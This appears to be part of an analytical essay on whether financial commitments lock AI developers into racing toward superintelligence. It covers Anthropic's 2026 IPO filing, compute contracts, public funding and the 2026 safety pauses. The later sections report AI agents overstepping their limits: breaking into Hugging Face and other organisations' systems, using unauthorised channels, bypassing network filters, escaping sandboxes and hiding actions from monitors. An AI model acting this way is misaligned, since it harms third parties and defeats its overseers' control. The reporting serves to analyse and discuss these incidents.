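Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to an algorithm that always moves downhill and so stops at the bottom of the nearest valley, though a much deeper one may lie beyond the next ridge. Scientists stay with established approaches partly because funders want early results and reviewers trust the methods they know. Mabrok worries that AI could make this worse. The comparison explains how a whole field could miss a better approach, but it is hard to test because nobody can measure the value of an undiscovered theory.

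Lock-in of this kind would weaken the second link, the claim that funded work leads to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the current approach can get there and, if it can't, a 50% chance that researchers will switch to one that can. The overall chance of superintelligence is then 80%. If lock-in reduces the chance of switching to 10%, the overall chance falls to 64%. Concentrating on the current approach might improve its own chances, but they would have to rise from 60% to about 78% to make up the difference. These numbers are invented, but they show how evidence of lock-in can count against the claim that investment leads to superintelligence, because lock-in makes the outcome depend more on one method working.

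How much any narrowing of the field matters depends on how wrong the current approach is. If language models only lack a few components, developers can add them, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo combined deep learning with older search techniques. If a different kind of neural network is needed, as LeCun believes, companies could still use most of their chips and engineers. A method that needed completely different hardware would be much harder to adopt, because its supporters might have to pay for new chips before they could show that it worked.

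## Financial records: how binding the spending commitments are

An AI company that loses faith in its methods still has to pay for the computers it has ordered. Few companies reveal how much they would owe, but Anthropic had to describe many of its contracts in 2026 to sell shares to the public. These contracts help test the claim that AI funding sustains itself, because they show which payments the company would still have to make if revenue fell or managers wanted to stop.

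A company must file a registration statement before it offers shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November. The shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, and six business partners invested another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

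### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computers and the infrastructure they need. The total includes some deals signed after 30 September and leases that have not yet started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

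The payments are largest in the next few years. After the first 12 months, they average about $116 billion a year through 2030, then about $30 billion a year for the following 15 years. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, revenue would almost match the payments due in the first 12 months but fall well short of the average of $116 billion a year due after that through 2030.

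Most of these commitments are new. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude most of its leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

### Why the press reported smaller totals

Anthropic left the total blank in October, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and got very different answers.

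The lowest figure, $417 billion, covers agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a summary of reporting by Fortune, adds $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted about $475 billion in contracts with six cloud computing suppliers, and as much as $750 billion once he included leased chips. One way to reach the higher figure is to add a $125.2 billion lease of chips from Broadcom and the full $150 billion of reserved capacity. The Wall Street Journal's figures give a similar total, with over $600 billion committed and another $150 billion possible, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

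The highest press figure, $807 billion, counts every contract named in the filing at its maximum value. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* cites it from a New York Times tally, and MarketWatch reached the same number. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against reading it as a measure of fixed debts, because it mixes firm commitments with possible spending. About $170 billion of the total has no fixed price: up to $150 billion for Google's chips and about $20 billion for AMD's.

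Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion excludes those two deals and is still larger. Without them, the contracts named in October come to about $637 billion, and Google's contract then grew by about $7 billion. The remaining amount, roughly $250 billion, comes from agreements that Anthropic either did not name or signed later. Some of it is probably rent for buildings, which would explain why the payments run until 2045, but outsiders cannot check the terms.

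### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in agreements that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, is in agreements without such terms. The proportion was similar in an earlier confidential draft, in which about 80% of a $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

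Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out the terms supplier by supplier. With Google's figure updated from the November amendment, the largest contracts are:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in rent for chips | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
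| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only if Nscale breaks the contract or misses its targets |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion can end if Lambda cannot lease a building in time |

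The SpaceX contract is one of the weakest commitments, though it looks like one of the largest. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic could leave by paying about $9 billion more, roughly three months' rent. SpaceX has the same right to end the contract, so Anthropic could also lose the computers while it still wanted them.

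The Amazon contract is far harder to escape. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a clause under which Anthropic, if it used only $70 billion of cloud services by April 2036, would still have to pay Amazon the remaining $40 billion. Because switching the computers off would save Anthropic nothing, the money is close to a sunk cost for its managers, and the sensible course is to use the computers for anything that earns more than the cost of running the business around them.

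Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its rent, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A default could also make much of the rent due at once. These terms give Anthropic a strong reason to keep its revenue growing even if its managers would rather slow down.

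A company can still get out of a contract that has no exit clause. Suppliers can agree to new terms, and several of Anthropic's have good reasons to. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so they might lose more by bankrupting the company than by reducing what it owes them. American law also lets a bankrupt company reject contracts it has not finished carrying out, which leaves its suppliers to claim damages alongside its other creditors. Anthropic would also owe less if its suppliers failed to deliver. It warned investors that some suppliers might be unable to borrow enough to buy the chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

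The contracts therefore make Anthropic's course hard to reverse, which is the middle of the three meanings of "commits", but not irreversible. They also don't limit what a government could order. If a law banned large training runs, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers, but courts and shareholders would have to deal with those debts.

### Customers who can leave at any time

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, compared with about $265.6 billion in minimum purchase commitments of its own. Most customers pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

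Anthropic's customers show little sign of leaving. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a retention figure of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But customers who can increase their spending that quickly can also reduce it quickly.

How far revenue would have to fall before the contracts became a serious problem depends partly on how much cash Anthropic has. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion more from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and $26 billion from its partners. The three amounts total about $237 billion.

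If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030, against $447.5 billion of commitments. Its cash would cover the gap of about $159 billion and leave about $78 billion for everything else. That is $18 billion a year, of which partner fees and marketing would take about $13 billion at current rates. If revenue fell by half, the gap would be about $303 billion, and Anthropic would run out of money before 2031 unless it got out of some of its contracts. Leaving its SpaceX contract in 2027 would recover a large part of the shortfall.

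This is better protection than the headline total suggests. Anthropic could survive several years without growth, so one bad quarter would not force it to chase revenue desperately. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile, with growth low enough that he expected to beat it about nine times in ten. But Anthropic has added several hundred billion dollars of commitments since then, and it told investors it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for them.

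Some of the funding also depends on further spending. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in three parts, each released when Anthropic reaches a target for computing capacity. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to leases or to installing their equipment. These suppliers are in effect paying a customer to buy from them. This sustains investment only while they believe that Anthropic will eventually earn the money from somebody else.

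### What the computers are for

Anthropic says the spending supports research, new model development, customer demand, and its own use of Claude. Research takes the largest share. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In November, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding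 up progress, and that it was considering a rule requiring people to review some research decisions. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports a warning that AI-assisted research could improve the models faster than Anthropic could develop safety measures.

These are statements to investors, who like to hear about rapid progress, although a company can be sued for misleading them. They are fairly good evidence that Anthropic intends its spending to lead to much more capable AI, but weaker evidence that the spending will do so.

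The contracts only require Anthropic to pay for computers. Anthropic can use the same chips to train a new model or answer customers' questions, and it runs them as one shared pool. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity because demand exceeded what it had. It could have avoided much of that expense by moving computers from research to serving customers. If Anthropic had stopped training larger models that summer, it would still have had a profitable use for most of its machines.

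Businesses pay for Claude largely because it is among the best models available, and they can easily switch to a rival's model. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to its models comparing poorly with OpenAI's for a time. A company that stopped improving its models while its rivals carried on would probably lose customers within months but still owe its suppliers for years. This is the main way commitments to buy computers create pressure to build more capable AI.

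That pressure depends on what rivals do. If every leading company stopped training larger models at the same time, none would fall behind, and all could keep selling their existing models. The contracts therefore give Anthropic a much better reason to refuse to stop alone than to refuse a general halt.

Public shareholders add less pressure at Anthropic than at most companies. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects four of its seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance its shareholders' profits against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety. These arrangements allow the founders to give up profit but don't require it, and Anthropic would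 still have to pay its suppliers.

### OpenAI and the largest technology companies

OpenAI's commitments are harder to assess because the company has not published its accounts. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and expects to sell shares by early 2027, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Its best-known plan is Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres. OpenAI expects to share the cost with the investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX.

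Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so OpenAI may not have cancelled anything. But the later plan averages roughly $120 billion a year, compared with $175 billion under the earlier one. This suggests that a good deal of the $1.4 trillion was flexible, and large announcements are weak evidence of commitment when the contracts aren't available to read.

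Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend the most per year. Their combined capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, was about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their combined plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

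These sums overlap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments. When Anthropic promises Amazon $110 billion, Amazon spends part of it on data centres and reports that as capital expenditure, so adding the two figures would count the same computers twice.

The four companies can also reduce their budgets more easily than Anthropic can leave its contracts, because they pay for much of the work from large existing profits and decide on new buildings as they go. In October 2022, for example, Meta expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion the following year. After its share price fell steeply, it cancelled some projects, redesigned its data centres and spent about $28 billion. That counts against the claim that such spending sustains itself, though Meta cut only part of its budget and was spending far more within two years.

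### How long chips, buildings and debts last

Computing equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, and its owner then has to decide whether to replace it. That decision is close to a natural stopping point, which Bostrom thought the path to superintelligence lacked.

| | How long it lasts | What that means for the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX contract | Until 2029, or 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Anthropic can reconsider at any time |
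| AI chips | About five years | Continuing requires new chips |
| Main cloud contracts | Seven to ten years | Anthropic pays even if it stops |
| Data-centre building | 20 years or more | The owner needs tenants for several generations of chips |
| Nuclear power plant | 40 years under a first American licence | The owner can sell the electricity to someone else |

The five-year life of a chip is an estimate based on Broadcom's leases. Technology companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips lose their value in two or three years, as better ones replace them. If he is right, AI companies are less profitable than they look, but they also have to decide more often whether to keep investing.

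A data centre's building outlasts its chips, so replacing the chips costs less than starting from scratch. Suppose the building and its power supply cost $10 billion and the chips cost $30 billion. Five years later the chips are obsolete. If a new set costs $30 billion and would earn $35 billion, the owner would profit from buying it, but a newcomer who also had to pay for a building would lose money. If the new chips would earn only $25 billion, both would lose money. Long-lived buildings therefore encourage further investment only when expected earnings fall within a fairly narrow range.

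A long lease can keep a company paying for space it no longer wants to use. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, due for delivery in 2027 and 2028. The lease will last through about four generations of chips. If Anthropic no longer wanted to train AI there, it would look for another use for the building or another tenant, much as BASF's engineers looked for new uses for their ammonia plants.

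The resale value of the chips also matters. According to the ratings agency KBRA, Google's chips may be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers use them.

Lenders have tried to protect themselves against this. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the lenders have to sell the equipment, Broadcom will make up the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the debt. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion, so it has a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business.

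### Public money

Governments also fund AI, but their largest announcements combine money already spent, grants not yet paid, and private investment that officials hope to attract.

The main American programme pays for chip factories. Congress gave it $39 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, mainly to make the country less dependent on factories in Asia. Three years later, Intel, one of the largest recipients, had received $2.2 billion in grants. The government then bought a 10% stake in Intel for another $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants.

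The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, but private investors had pledged about €150 billion of this. The plan included a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, so that European companies and scientists could train advanced models without depending on American ones.

China's government set up a third state fund for the chip industry in 2024, with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. Investors pay in such capital over several years. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for wide use of ordinary AI products, with more than 70% adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027.

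State investment funds in the Gulf are spending oil money on AI to earn income from sources other than oil. MGX is helping to pay for Stargate, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company called Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and Arabic language models.

These programmes have practical aims, such as a secure supply of chips, independence from foreign companies and economic growth, which they can achieve without superintelligence. But they all add computing power that anyone trying to build superintelligence could use. They also create factories and jobs that politicians will want to protect. Public money has probably been less binding than private contracts so far, because officials can delay a grant, as they did with Intel's, more easily than Anthropic could cancel its contract with Amazon.

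### Whether a crash would end the path

Share prices around the world fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 as investors began to doubt that data centres would earn enough to repay the debt that financed them. Investors' valuation of Anthropic dropped from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week in October, then returned to about $2 trillion when its shares began trading. It could easily fall again. More than half of 32 very large listings studied by the financial company Truist lost at least 50% at some point in their first year of trading, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

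In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, also warned, telling Reuters that the AI boom could end in a crash like the dot-com crash that began in 2000. He thought a crash was less likely to damage the whole financial system this time, because technology companies were mostly spending their own cash rather than borrowing. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic's suppliers are borrowing tens of billions of dollars to buy chips for it. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, has pointed out that guarantees like Broadcom's protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider system.

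A crash would first stop new orders. Companies would finish some half-built data centres and abandon others, and developers with little cash might go bankrupt. But the chips would still exist, and the bankrupt developers' creditors would sell or rent them cheaply. If prices fell by two-thirds, a training run that used to cost $3 billion would cost about $1 billion, and a company with plenty of cash, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, might find it worthwhile. Something similar happened after the dot-com crash, when cheap fibre-optic cables left behind by failed telephone companies helped the internet keep growing.

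Cables can last for decades, but without new purchases, most of today's stock of chips would be obsolete within about five years. A crash followed by a recovery in two or three years would therefore delay superintelligence but do little else to prevent it. A crash that kept investors away for ten years would be more like the AI winters, when researchers had to use cheap machines. Such a long crash would be strong evidence against the idea that funding sustains itself, even if someone revived the work later.

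Governments might step in before that happened. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, but then said OpenAI was not asking for this. Altman wrote the next day that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout because, he said, if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

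Sacks's argument works well for the failure of a single company, but less well if several fail together and cause their lenders to fail, which is when governments usually abandon promises not to bail companies out. The Intel deal also shows the Trump administration is willing to own part of a company it considers important to national security. Some kind of rescue is therefore quite likely in a severe crash, though governments could rescue the banks and let the AI developers fail.

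A government could rescue an AI developer without putting AI development back on its old course. When the US government saved General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and made the company produce a new business plan. A government that rescued an AI developer would have similar power, and could require the developer to stop doing larger training runs as a condition of the money. If the government were mainly worried about losing to China, it would probably ask for more large training runs instead.

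## What happened when AI developers paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026, though no crash or government order forced them to. Before the pauses, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can't Slow the Race* reported that Pavan Kushwaha, who runs a security company, considered a pause by one developer commercially impossible, for much the same reason as Vinge.

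The strongest version of the lock-in argument implies that no developer will stop work if stopping costs it money. A more moderate version allows short, partial pauses that end before rivals gain much. A short pause to repair a security failure counts against the strong version but is only weak evidence against the moderate one, because both free and locked-in developers could be expected to pause briefly. Suppose a developer that is free to stop would pause for two weeks after a serious failure 90% of the time, and a locked-in one would do so 70% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw such a pause, should raise the probability that the developer is free from 50% to only 56%. A pause long enough to lose customers would be much better evidence that the developer is free.

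### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It resumed this use fairly quickly with restrictions, then checked the remaining work case by case.

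OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider halt. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this late stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

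OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it had announced that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the "Critical" level defined in its safety rules. Those rules required better safeguards before work could continue at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

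OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had new security requirements in place. It still held back some smaller experiments. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement that slowed it.

It is hard to tell how much this cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is little for a company of this kind. Anthropic, for example, spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of the year. The new monitoring may be the larger expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, and unlike the pause, it has no end date.

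### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with work in which those models used tools (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

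This pause covered more than the one in August but ended sooner. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that paying customers kept their access throughout.

During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between machines and reached the live internet. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. But it had restarted its largest run only 23 days before the September incident, after repairs it considered good enough. The company had ended its August pause too early, at least by the standard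 it applied a month later.

Outsiders could not confirm that the second round of repairs was enough either. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

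The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Dropping a nearly finished model probably cost OpenAI more than stopping for 11 days, since it had already paid for the training and could have sold the model at once.

But OpenAI kept building models of that kind. In November it published measurements of its models' progress that included GPT-6.2 and an unnamed later model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap and expects progress to keep accelerating. If thezvi is right, the pauses delayed particular models but did not slow the company's overall progress by much.

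### Anthropic's suspensions and delays

Anthropic's first pause also followed a failed test. An outside testing partner had left an internet connection on by mistake, and four Claude models got into other organisations' systems during sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after publishing this.

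Anthropic's later delay came at an earlier stage of development, the long first stage called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Every new generation of models has to start with it. In October, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

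On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be the same delay, since the reasons are similar. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders.

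Amodei also disclosed two other delays, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. Stricter detection could cost it sales. Based on percentages in The Indian Express (2026), 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

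The pretraining delay is the best evidence against lock-in of all the pauses. Anthropic was not responding to an emergency, and it kept paying its suppliers while it reassigned people who could have been building the next product.

The delay cost Anthropic less than it might seem, because the company could use the idle training computers to serve customers. Better protection against theft is also worth paying for on commercial grounds alone. Anthropic was in a good position to wait because it had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available that autumn.

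Investors did not seem alarmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8%, at $99, around the time of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, since prices move for many reasons, but the rise would have reassured a company that expected any delay to lower its share price.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead. Thezvi similarly reads the company's later filing to investors to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down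 only if the rest of the industry did too.

Companies that write their own rules can also change them during a crisis. While parts of Astra's training were still on hold, OpenAI was revising the safety framework that had required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI presented the revision as a way to strengthen the rules, and it may well be, but no outsider had to approve it.

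OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models when it paused. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. Google went on to release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan website. The releases show that nobody held back a finished product out of solidarity, but not that anyone sped up to take advantage, because the companies had probably trained most of these models before OpenAI paused. Meta delayed one of its Muse models that September over its own safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry had no need to slow down.

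The pauses don't seem to have driven customers away. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% from the second quarter to the third. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September, although the later figure comes from unnamed sources. Growth like this makes a short pause easier to afford, but it also increases what a developer could lose from a long one.

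### Calls to slow the whole industry

Amodei and others argued that developers would do better to slow down together. In July, the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet.

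His plan had three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, wrote that "Dario is right".

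Amodei did not want training to stop. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be valuable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He asks Congress for binding rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop the next one. Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait of this kind, with an exception for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents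 the company's voluntary measures as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. He wants developers to measure how well their models predict text and to agree not to go below a certain score until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-4 scores about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledges a serious weakness in the measure, which is that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its score.

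According to Exame, Pachocki also thinks that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2026 mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing, and less because of automation. This differs from Amodei's explanation. If Pachocki is right, limits on using AI in AI research would not affect the main cause of the acceleration.

Altman backed the proposal, but no other developer had publicly agreed to it when Pachocki published it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had warned in October, after Altman presented three versions of the idea to his employees, that getting other developers to agree could be difficult. Even the easiest step, giving evaluators full access, has proved awkward. Thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not providing the full access they promised because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

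Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei's regulator would hold enormous unchecked power, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would shut out newcomers. His criticism is a good reason to design the regulator carefully, but a developer that only wanted to protect its position would not also need to delay its own next model.

### The White House and Texas

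President Trump did not want to slow AI down. In mid-September he dismissed the idea of guardrails, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Three days later, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, it might help rivals see what the others are doing, but it adds no penalty for carrying on alone.

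His position may not decide the matter for long. Democrats won a House majority in November, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centres. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said AI regulation would be a top priority. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

State officials can also slow the industry without passing a law about superintelligence. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in 2026. A pause like this limits how quickly developers can add computing power, and developers cannot end it when a rival releases a better model. They can still train on the computers they already have or look for electricity in another state.

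### Whether a longer halt would hold

A pause gets more expensive as rivals pull ahead. Suppose that their time horizons, the length of task their models can complete, keep doubling every four months. A developer that made no progress while it paused would then face this gap when it started again:

| Length of pause | Growth in rivals' time horizon |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.06 times |
| Six weeks | 1.27 times |
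| Six months | 2.8 times |
| One year | 8 times |

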